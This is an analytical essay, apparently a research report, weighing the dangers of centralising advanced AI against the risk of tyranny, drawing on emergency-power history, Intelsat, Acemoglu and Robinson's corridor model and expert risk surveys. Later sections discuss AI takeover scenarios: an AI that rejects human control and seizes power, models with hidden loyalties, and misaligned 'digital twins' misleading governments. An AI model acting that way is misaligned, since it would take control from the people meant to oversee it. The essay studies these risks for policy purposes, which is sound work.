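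A renewal vote that requires a burdensome campaign can persuade leaders to return control, provided they would obey the result. If a leader has a probability v of winning and campaigning lowers their payoff by c, seeking renewal is worth 60 + 40v − c, so returning control is better when c is more than 40v. A leader with a one-in-four chance of winning would return control voluntarily if c were more than 10. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", which would reduce v over time by requiring a larger parliamentary majority to continue an emergency the longer it lasted.

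### What happens to emergency powers

In republican Rome, a dictator's powers lapsed after six months, and for centuries dictators stepped down. According to tradition, Cincinnatus did so after about two weeks. His soldiers were citizens with farms to return to, and he could not have relied on them to keep him in power. By the first century BC, generals had armies loyal to them personally. Sulla captured Rome with his and became dictator without a time limit, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar also took power with his own army, and became dictator for life. The six-month limit worked only while soldiers would not help a dictator ignore it, and a leader with an army of robots that obeyed him would not need soldiers' help.

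National emergencies can accumulate when they are easy to renew, as they have in the United States. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 (Becky Little, History.com). Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. By February 2021, 38 emergencies were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2021).

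The oldest emergency, over Iran, dates from November 1979, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists its latest renewal in November 2025. A second Iranian emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and then continued. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but the president had already declared a new one that protected the same property. In September 2026, Trump renewed the emergency declared after the 9/11 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

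Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a simple majority in both houses. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that the Supreme Court took this power away in 1983, so Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to override the president's veto. American law therefore makes an emergency hard to end from the first day, unlike Ackerman's escalator, which would make one steadily harder to continue.

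Most of the emergencies restrict the property and finances of particular people, so their number overstates the problem. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) finds that presidents rarely abused emergency powers before 2019, apart from the economic powers used for sanctions. That year Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. By Diamond's count, Trump issued roughly as many non-economic emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any earlier president had in four or eight years. The courts still provide some restraint, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs he had imposed under an emergency. But for decades the main safeguard was presidents' self-restraint, which offered no protection against a president who lacked it.

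Sunset clauses, which end a power unless legislators vote to renew it, have a mixed record. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after 9/11, put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two and a related power until March 2020, when all three lapsed, more than 18 years after the act passed, because Congress couldn't agree on terms. Constitutions increasingly contain a similar provision. The share that set a time limit on emergencies and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from just under 19% in 1979 to about 36% in 2017.

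Statistical evidence also suggests that emergencies are dangerous for democracies. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%.

Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains how the two researchers arrived at the earlier figure. They measured democracy with a dataset based on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, which contained 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. They combined it with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality. Democracy collapsed in 86% of the cases where a significant decline coincided with an emergency. One example is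 Turkey, where the government used emergency powers after a failed coup in 2016 to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, the chance would be 3.5% in a year with an emergency, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The study also doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the decline. A crisis can both weaken a democracy and lead to an emergency, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one. In the earlier version, Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

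Whether emergency powers harm democracy seems to depend on the type of emergency. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and where opposition parties could investigate the government, and it also depended on how the emergency provisions were designed. An AI emergency would be man-made, and secrecy about the most dangerous models could keep courts and opposition parties from seeing what the government was doing.

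### Intelsat's interim agreement

The most encouraging precedent is Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Eleven countries founded it on 20 August 1964 under an agreement they called interim. Article IX required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, according to *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. Governments began negotiating in Washington in February 1969. About 80 countries agreed in 1971 to share control more broadly, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The United States had held a majority of the votes under the interim agreement, while the permanent one capped any member's share at 40%.

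Article IX set a deadline only for a report, and the interim agreement remained in force for another four years. The United States also had good reasons to share control. An international call needs a ground station at each end, so the satellites were worth little without foreign partners, and owning them would never have let the United States rule those partners. In terms of the game, keeping control was worth little more to the United States than returning it, and possibly less.

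Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would apply the same approach to a project led by the United States. The other founders would be Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's permission, so the project would have at least a short monopoly. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

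The plan would also give the other founders some means of resisting the United States. Half the computing power would be outside American territory, and all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% and the other founders 15% between them.

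With 52% of the votes, however, the United States could block any major decision, including a change to the treaty. The draft has no rule that would shut the project down if members missed the deadline for a permanent agreement. The United States could therefore benefit from letting the talks fail and the interim rules continue. The founders could prevent this by agreeing that the project's chips would stop working on the deadline unless a new treaty was in force, though that might end the monopoly while it was still needed.

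Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The plan's author has become less sure that an international project is desirable, partly because commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment.

### Why control of AI would be harder to return

Advanced AI might make the United States steadily better able to ignore its partners, which satellites didn't do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. One difficulty, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. If keeping control were worth 1,000 in the game instead of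 100, the leader would return it only if the chance of being overthrown was above 94%.

They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. The officials who make a promise may leave office or change their minds, and rivals may expect a government to become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Concern for its reputation might not restrain the government either, because voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries, especially if the voters themselves gain from it.

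Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals doubt that AI could bring such power or that the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war in those cases. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to abuse its advantage, even if its intentions changed.

It is also unclear what returning control of AI would involve. A Roman dictator only had to leave office. If a project published a dangerous model, anyone could misuse it. If the project said it had deleted the model, outsiders would have to verify that it hadn't kept a copy. The project could also share control of the model with more governments, but they would first need to check it for hidden loyalties.

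Someone would also have to decide when the danger was over, which is usually harder to judge than the end of a war or a flood. Five years without a catastrophe under an AI monopoly could mean that the danger has passed, or that only the monopoly is preventing one. The leader would have the best evidence, but also the most to lose from admitting that the danger had passed. Goertzel's argument that technology lets small groups do more and more damage also implies that the danger will grow unless defences improve faster. The case for centralizing could then be stronger when the leader is due to give up control than it was at the start.

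With a fixed date, no one has to settle that question, but a late date may be impossible to enforce. Suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of removing a leader who refuses to go, and this chance halves every year as the leader's AI improves. With the original payoffs, the leader would prefer to return control only during the first year. After five years the chance would be 2.5%. Outsiders might therefore have to insist on a handover while AI was still dangerous, because by the time it was safe they could no longer enforce one.

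## Whether a state can be strong enough and still restrained

Outsiders can enforce a handover only if they are strong enough, and the same is true of citizens trying to control their own government. Most plans for preventing an AI catastrophe need a state that can inspect data centres, protect model weights and overrule rich companies. Aschenbrenner trusts that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders would restrain such a state. Buterin fears that whoever offers protection will stay in charge.

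In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) call this the Gilgamesh problem, after the king in one of the oldest surviving stories. Gilgamesh builds a splendid city and then abuses its people, so the gods create an equal, Enkidu, to restrain him. The two fight, but then become friends and go off to kill a monster together. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that checks and balances among the powerful generally fail unless ordinary people are organised well enough to enforce them.

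### Three kinds of Leviathan

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes compared the state to Leviathan, a sea monster in the Bible. He thought people should submit to it because the alternative was a war of everyone against everyone. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that people need a state to protect them from violence, but they think Hobbes was wrong to assume that any strong state would do. They define liberty as freedom from dominance, which means that nobody is in a position to impose their will on you arbitrarily, even if they haven't yet done so. They distinguish three kinds of state:

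- A **despotic Leviathan** is strong, and its people have no say in how it uses its strength. Their examples include Nazi Germany and modern China. A state of this kind would still be despotic in years when it happened to treat people well.
- An **absent Leviathan** is too weak to enforce laws or settle disputes. Sometimes violence follows. Elsewhere strict customs keep the peace, but they also trap people, especially women, in subordinate roles.
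- A **shackled Leviathan** is strong, but so is society, which can vote leaders out, protest and organise. The United States and Britain are examples.

The narrow corridor is the range in which state and society are balanced closely enough for liberty to last. Both have to keep getting stronger to stay in it. When a state takes on new tasks, people need new ways to watch it, and a better organised public then demands more from the state. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If a state set up an agency with the power to stop AI training, it would be taking on a new task. If the public gained no new way to challenge the agency's decisions, the country would move towards despotism even if every official were honest.

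Fear of the state can also leave it too weak. Lebanon's religious communities share out government posts, and each worries that another might capture a stronger state and use it against them. When Acemoglu and Robinson wrote, the country had not held a census since 1932. Parliament met only twice in 2013. When the country's main landfill closed in 2015, the government had no alternative ready, and rubbish piled up in Beirut.

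The theory's most hopeful claim is that a shackled state should end up more capable than a despotic one. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that Chinese officials sell government jobs and that parents have to bribe their children's schools. To control corruption, a government needs people to report it, and people are reluctant to report to a government they don't trust. If the same is true of AI, engineers would be more willing to report a secret training run to a regulator they trusted than to one they feared. Accountability would then make prevention more effective, and the centralization dilemma would be less severe than it looks.

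### State and society as competing investors

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn the theory into a mathematical model with two players, the elite that controls the state and the rest of society. It works as follows:

1. The state has strength *s* and society has strength *x*, each between 0 and 1. The state's strength is its ability to collect taxes and carry out decisions. Society's is its ability to act together, for example by voting, protesting or going on strike.
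2. Each side can invest to become stronger. Strength wears away at a constant rate, so a side that stops investing gets weaker.
3. Investment costs more when a side's strength is below a threshold, γ. A country's first tax office is harder to set up than its tenth.
4. The two sides compete for the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The state wins if *s* is at least *x* + σ, where σ is a random number that represents luck. Luck can favour either side, and small amounts are likelier than large ones.

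A little extra strength is valuable only if it changes who wins. This is most likely when the two sides are evenly matched, so both then have good reason to invest. If one side is far ahead, a little more strength rarely changes the outcome, so the weaker side gives up. The stronger side then invests less too because it no longer has a serious rival, as Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) explain in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an earlier version of the work. Once the weaker side's strength drops below γ, its investment costs rise and it has even less chance of recovering.

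An example with invented numbers shows how this produces three stable outcomes. Suppose the value of extra strength is 1 minus the gap between the two sides. Each side compares this value with the cost of the last bit of investment it needs to maintain its current strength. That cost is 0.5 for a side with a strength of at least 0.3. Below 0.3, the shortfall is added to the cost, so a side at 0.2 has a cost of 0.6. A side grows stronger if the value is above its cost and weaker if the value is below it.

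| Start | Value of extra strength | What happens | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0.5, society 0.4 | 0.9 | Both sides grow | State 1, society 1 |
| State 0.7, society 0.2 | 0.5 | Society shrinks, then the state slackens | State 0.5, society 0 |
| State 0.2, society 0.7 | 0.5 | The state shrinks, then society slackens | State 0, society 0.5 |

The state in the first row starts out weaker than the state in the second but ends up twice as strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call the three outcomes inclusive, despotic and weak, and illustrate them with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro.

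In 1291, men from three Swiss cantons swore to defend one another and to accept no judge who was an outsider or had bought his office. Local nobles and monasteries held authority over the cantons, under the Habsburg dukes of Austria, but ordinary men also took part in the cantons' assemblies. The Habsburgs tried to restore control by force and lost. The threat of further attacks led the cantons to build a stronger common government, which their assemblies could keep in check.

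Prussia's ruler, Frederick William, began with more control over his territories. In 1653 he persuaded the assembly of nobles and other groups in Brandenburg to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years. He also won the right to collect the tax himself, and used the money to start building a bureaucracy. Although the grant was temporary, the tax collectors it paid for soon helped him tax people without the assemblies' consent. He also arrested or intimidated leading opponents, and by 1659 the assemblies dealt only with local matters.

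In Montenegro, the clans were much stronger than their ruler, a bishop who could not force them to do anything. They saw any central authority as a threat to their freedom. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted and declared themselves an independent state. A member of one of these clans assassinated him in 1860.

In this model, whether a government should have more powerful AI depends on where the country starts, because the same change can help one country and ruin another. Suppose AI adds 0.5 to the state's strength in the numerical example. The weak state in the third row rises to 0.7, the same as society, and both then grow to 1. The balanced state in the first row rises to 1 while society is still at 0.4. The gap is now 0.6, so extra strength is worth only 0.4, and the country slides into despotism.

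The three outcomes also depend on both sides being fairly impatient. If they care enough about the distant future, only the inclusive outcome is stable, presumably because the weaker side is willing to make sacrifices now for strength it will need later. Emergencies tend to make people less patient, which is another reason to build society's strength before one begins.

### How AGI could push a country out of the corridor

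In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea of the corridor to AI that is at least as good as skilled professionals at most intellectual work. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

On the despotic side, AI would make surveillance much cheaper. Police often look at camera footage only after someone reports a crime, whereas AI could analyse every feed live. A government could then punish every minor offence, including many that lawmakers expected officers to overlook. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which in 2022 had to recall self-driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it. Most people would find it draconian if the authorities held them to the same standard.

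The state could become too weak to govern if individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than it does. They could use AGI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might overwhelm regulators even if nobody meant to hide anything. Some groups could use AI to manipulate elections or organise an insurgency, and people might stop looking to the state for protection.

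Bullock and colleagues trace these effects through three parts of government:

- **Individual decisions.** AI could take over work that requires judgement, such as analysing policy or detecting fraud. This might make government fairer. The US tax authority audits many poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check, and better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision, and if many agencies used the same model, they would all make the same mistake.
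- **The structure of agencies.** A single AI system could replace many layers of officials. Unless its designers deliberately spread control of it, a handful of people would make the decisions.
- **Democratic feedback.** An AI "digital twin" trained on a citizen's views could tell the government what that person wants on far more issues than anyone has time to vote on. But whoever chose the twins' training data could influence millions of votes, and misaligned twins would mislead the government about what people wanted.

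The second channel worsens the centralization dilemma most, because an agency run by one AI system would have few officials left who could refuse an order.

Bullock and colleagues propose several remedies, some of them technical. Privacy-enhancing technologies could let a government check one fact about a person or company without seeing the rest of their data. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, could help people understand why an AI reached a decision. They also want humans to keep overseeing AI within government, and they want AI tools that let millions of people take part in policy debates. They take Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds corrections to posts, as one example to follow. It favours notes that users on different political sides find helpful, and anyone can inspect its code. Finally, they want governments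 to test new institutions on a small scale and plan for failures.

These are sensible ideas for a government that wants to remain accountable, but other governments can decline to adopt them. Acemoglu and Robinson are sceptical of liberty that rulers hand down. They contrast the British suffragettes, who won the vote by organising and breaking the law, with the United Arab Emirates, whose government gave out awards for gender balance in 2018, all of them to men. On this view, which safeguards a government announces matters less than whether anybody could stop it from removing them.

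### A compute registry, a national project and safety reports

The corridor gives a way to compare AI policies by asking how much each one strengthens the state and how much it strengthens society.

A compute registry would record who owns large numbers of advanced AI chips and where they keep them. It would mostly strengthen the state, which can't enforce a compute cap without knowing where the chips are. Companies and citizens might oppose such a count, as Lebanon's communities have, because they fear how officials would use it. Society would gain too if the government included its own chips, published totals, and let courts and legislators check the entries. People could then find out if officials were secretly building a large AI project. Privacy-enhancing technologies might let an inspector confirm that a data centre had stayed below a limit without seeing its customers' data.

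A single national project would strengthen the state far more. It would also weaken society, because independent companies would lose the staff and models that let them question the government's claims. If the two sides were balanced, that could end the balance. But if an AI company had become too powerful for the government to control, a national project might restore the balance. Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, which amounts to predicting that the state will soon be too weak. The state didn't seem too weak in June 2026, when one government order took two of Anthropic's models offline. Davidson's proposal for a project that only pre-trains models would weaken society less, since private companies would keep much of their expertise.

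Published safety reports would help both the state and society a little. Officials would learn what companies' models could do, and so would journalists, voters and courts. Khan proposes that companies file unredacted reports confidentially with a regulator, which would strengthen the state. Public reports would strengthen society only as far as companies left the important evidence in. People must also be able to act on what they read. As Acemoglu and Robinson argue, even a constitution does little to protect people who aren't vigilant. A report on a dangerous model would do more good in a country where employees could safely refuse to work on it and legislators could force the company's executives to testify.

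### How well the theory fits AI

Critics question whether the history supports the theory. Nobody can measure how strong state and society were in 1640, so it is easy to infer where a country started from how it ended up. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that war pushed Switzerland into the range that leads to an inclusive state and pushed Prussia out of it, while in Montenegro it changed little. A theory that can explain all three results after the fact may not help much in predicting the next one. Acemoglu and Robinson do make some predictions that could prove wrong, such as that China will find it very hard to build an inclusive state however rich it gets.

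Prussia and Switzerland may also have been very different to begin with, which could explain why they diverged. In the 2018 version, Acemoglu and Robinson describe feudalism in Prussia's eastern lands as "possibly the most intense in Europe".

The evidence that restrained states become stronger is also thin. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 Swiss governments collected about 10% of national income in taxes, twice the Prussian share. Switzerland's central government collected only about 1.8% of national income. They could not find figures for the cantons, which raised most of the taxes, so they relied partly on the ratio of local to federal taxes in data that begin in 1965. Even if the estimate is right, a state that is good at collecting taxes may not be good at stopping a dangerous AI project within days.

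Speed is a problem for the whole theory. The Swiss confederation began in 1291 and did not take its final form until 1848. Societies can sometimes adapt much faster. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Sweden, where a new political coalition responded to the Great Depression by expanding the state while keeping it under democratic control. But a government could set up an AI agency in months, and the public might need years to learn how to supervise it. The model also leaves out catastrophes that could end the contest for both sides, so it offers no way to judge how much risk of despotism is worth accepting to prevent one.

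AI companies don't fit neatly on the side of either the state or society. Acemoglu and Robinson include the power of economic elites in the power of the state, which would put Anthropic's executives on the same side as the Pentagon. But in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were opponents in court, and employees of rival companies supported Anthropic. Bullock and colleagues instead worry that private groups with AGI could weaken the state. If one company built AGI first, Bullock and colleagues' approach would suggest a risk of an absent Leviathan, while Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram would suggest a risk of a despotic one. The first risk is a reason to strengthen the government, and the second is a reason to strengthen the public against both the government and the company.

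In a contest with three sides, two can also combine against the third, a risk that the two-player model leaves out. A government and an AI company may restrain each other for a while, as Gilgamesh and Enkidu did, and then find that they have more to gain by working together.

The most serious doubt is that AI could weaken society by replacing people's labour. In the basic model, the country's income is fixed, so the state doesn't need its people to produce anything. Their work matters only because it helps them resist, for instance by striking. If AI replaced soldiers and officials as well as workers, society would lose much of its strength. In the numerical example, suppose state and society both have a strength of 1 and automation reduces society's to 0.6. Extra strength is then worth 0.6 to society, which is more than the cost of 0.5, so society recovers. If automation reduces society's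 strength to 0.4, society never recovers. If automation also made organising permanently harder, raising society's cost to 0.7, society would not recover even from a fall to 0.6.

History gives some reason to take this seriously. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that cheap iron weapons helped ordinary Greeks stand up to their rulers, because only the elite could afford bronze ones. Bullock and colleagues cite a similar argument that factories made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Both changes gave power to large numbers of people because rulers needed them or had to fear them, and an army of robots would have the opposite effect.

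AI might also give people new kinds of strength by helping them organise, negotiate with one another and find wrongdoing in thousands of pages of government records. But they could easily lose that strength if it depends on access to someone else's model, as customers of Fable 5 found in June. Anyone who had downloaded an open model would have kept it, including people planning to misuse it.

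## How the two dangers compare in likelihood, severity and permanence

People who agree about how AI might upset the balance between state and society can still disagree about centralizing AI, because they expect different things to go wrong. Hadshar and Davidson, who tentatively oppose a single Western project, put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, think developers are not on track to solve misalignment. Much of the argument therefore depends on how likely each danger is, how bad it would be, and whether people could recover from it.

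### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate both dangers on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. About two-thirds of the participants worked at universities or other research organisations, and 4% worked at frontier AI companies.

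The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual, and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These were the average chances of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks:

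| Risk | Experts on this risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the risks means little. The experts seem to consider power centralization about as serious as the dangers that centralizing AI is supposed to prevent. When all the experts chose their three most worrying risks, 23.5% included power centralization and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

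But the percentages can't be used as the chances of an AI catastrophe and of a dictatorship. The study counts both a $100 billion financial loss and worldwide authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues admit that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, which their scale also treats as catastrophic. Their definition of power centralization includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating just from expecting the owners of AI companies to become extremely rich. Stricter definitions lead to much lower numbers. In forecasting tournaments that the study mentions, one of which set its threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

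The choice of experts probably affected the ratings too. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. The participants disagreed most about the worst outcomes, which have little precedent. They also finished months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nobody asked them how their ratings would change if one project replaced all the frontier developers, which someone deciding whether to centralize would need to know.

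### Caplan's 5%

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and then last for at least 1,000 more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

His estimate depends heavily on how many countries there are. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number doesn't fall and 25% if it falls to one. He expects any world government to begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, there would be no free country left to show people a better way to live. He also thinks it matters who controls a technology. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower his estimate to 3% if parents were free to use it as they liked, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

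Caplan recognised the centralization dilemma in general terms, warning that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. He accepted that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, but thought that few problems in history had been as intolerable as people believed. On the blog Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the threats in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause, and he had never lost a night's sleep over the threat in his own chapter. Someone who shares his view of world government but is much more afraid of AI could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

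Bostrom suggested in his essay on singletons that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough. In December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind the best public one, which supports Caplan if three months is too short to take over the world. Three months may be enough if AI starts improving much faster, and the actual lead would be longer if the leading company's unreleased models are much further ahead.

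### Whether rule by a person would be better than rule by AI

Tyrannies could vary greatly in severity. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. But 80,000 Hours notes that a ruler who faced no threat to their power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. AI could also make the ruler's subjects very rich. 80,000 Hours doesn't find these arguments for a milder tyranny especially compelling. It adds that even a kind ruler could do lasting damage by never questioning today's moral beliefs. If the Romans had been able to make their morality permanent, slavery might still be legal.

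AI catastrophes vary just as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but never regain any influence over the future. If someone used AI to cause a pandemic that killed ten million people, that would also count as an AI catastrophe in this report. Civilisation would recover, though, and a permanent tyranny would be much worse.

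The closest comparison is between a person who uses AI to take over the world and an AI that takes over for itself, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He starts by observing that AI models are nicer and more patient than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch a model far more closely than anyone can watch a child.

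However, the person or AI that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. An AI takeover would mean that the AI's training had gone badly wrong, and its aims could be very strange, since nobody knows much about what future AI will value. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and that they might still have given it fairly decent values. A person who took over would probably be unusually self-obsessed and might enjoy cruelty or revenge, which an AI has less reason to do. People are also more likely than AI to make enormous mistakes, though a dictator could avoid some by taking an AI's advice.

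His main doubt is that future models may train mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and an AI driven to get things done might fill the future with something people would find worthless. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Several readers disagreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* in its LessWrong discussion. One objected that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify the measuring rulers in the images instead. The same reader argued that AI would be much more likely than a dictator to wipe humanity out, since almost no competent person wants that, and most of what people want beyond their physical needs involves other people. The reader added that people who survive under a dictator might eventually be free again. Another reader replied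 that past tyrants kept people alive partly because they needed their cooperation, and that a dictator with advanced AI might replace everyone with artificial companions.

A third reader thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is hard, AI is more likely to take over and more likely to have terrible values when it does. This may help explain why people disagree so much. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will tend to consider an AI catastrophe both more likely and worse than tyranny, while someone who thinks it is easy may reverse both judgements.

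### How autocracies have ended and what AI would change

The argument that living people might one day be free again depends on their chances of outlasting the regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 political regimes, democratic and autocratic, in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. The regimes ended most often through coups or through changes guided by their own leaders. Regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries, especially through popular uprisings, and in countries with slow or negative economic growth.

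Dictators have usually had most to fear from their own side. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that insiders organised more than two-thirds of those removals. In *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator dies after concentrating great power in his own hands.

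The end of a dictatorship doesn't always bring freedom, though. Geddes, Wright and Frantz studied 280 autocratic regimes in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* and found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

Caplan thinks the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed because their most tyrannical leaders died and their successors were less committed. Both regimes were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Officials lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its officials from learning about those countries, but it would then fall behind them economically and militarily. A world government would not have this problem, and neither would a few equally stagnant dictatorships that had divided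 the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

Caplan therefore thought better surveillance of the public would do little to make totalitarianism last, because the public was rarely the threat. He worried more about brain scans that could detect doubters in the ruling party, drugs or genetic engineering that would make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. He didn't discuss replacing officials with AI that never doubts, which might solve the problem more directly.

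| How autocracies have ended | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong for the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers or officials stage a coup | AI does their jobs and obeys the ruler | The AI is misaligned or secretly loyal to someone else |
| The ruler or a successor reforms the regime | AI keeps enforcing the original ruler's wishes | The ruler has a change of heart |
| The people rise up | Machines do the work and the fighting | Rebels get powerful AI of their own |
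| Other countries win a war or set a better example | The regime conquers them or controls what officials learn | Free countries keep up in AI |

AI would have to remove nearly all these causes to make a regime permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a dictatorship has a 5% chance of ending each year, so it lasts 20 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 1%, the dictatorship would last a century on average, but would have only about a 0.004% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. It would need a yearly risk of about 0.07% to have an even chance of lasting that long.

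This is some comfort, but nobody knows how far AI could reduce the risk. If there is a 10% chance that AI could reduce it practically to zero, there is about a 10% chance that the dictatorship would be permanent. A dictatorship in one country would also be much less secure than one that ruled the world, because nothing inside a country can remove the influence of its neighbours.

### An illustrative calculation

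A formula can combine these judgements. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe, q the chance of tyranny if no catastrophe occurs, and s the badness of tyranny relative to catastrophe, so that 0.5 means half as bad. The expected loss is p + (1 − p)qs. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Arrangement | p | q | Expected loss | Loss if s = 0.25 | Loss if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
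| Many developers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.04s | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| One project | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.225s | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| One project with safeguards | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.09s | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Without safeguards, one project and many developers are equally bad when s is about 0.54. One project is better if tyranny is less bad than that, and many developers are better if it is worse. If safeguards reduce the single project's q to 0.10 and continue to hold, one project is better as long as s is below 2, so it is better even if tyranny is somewhat worse than catastrophe.

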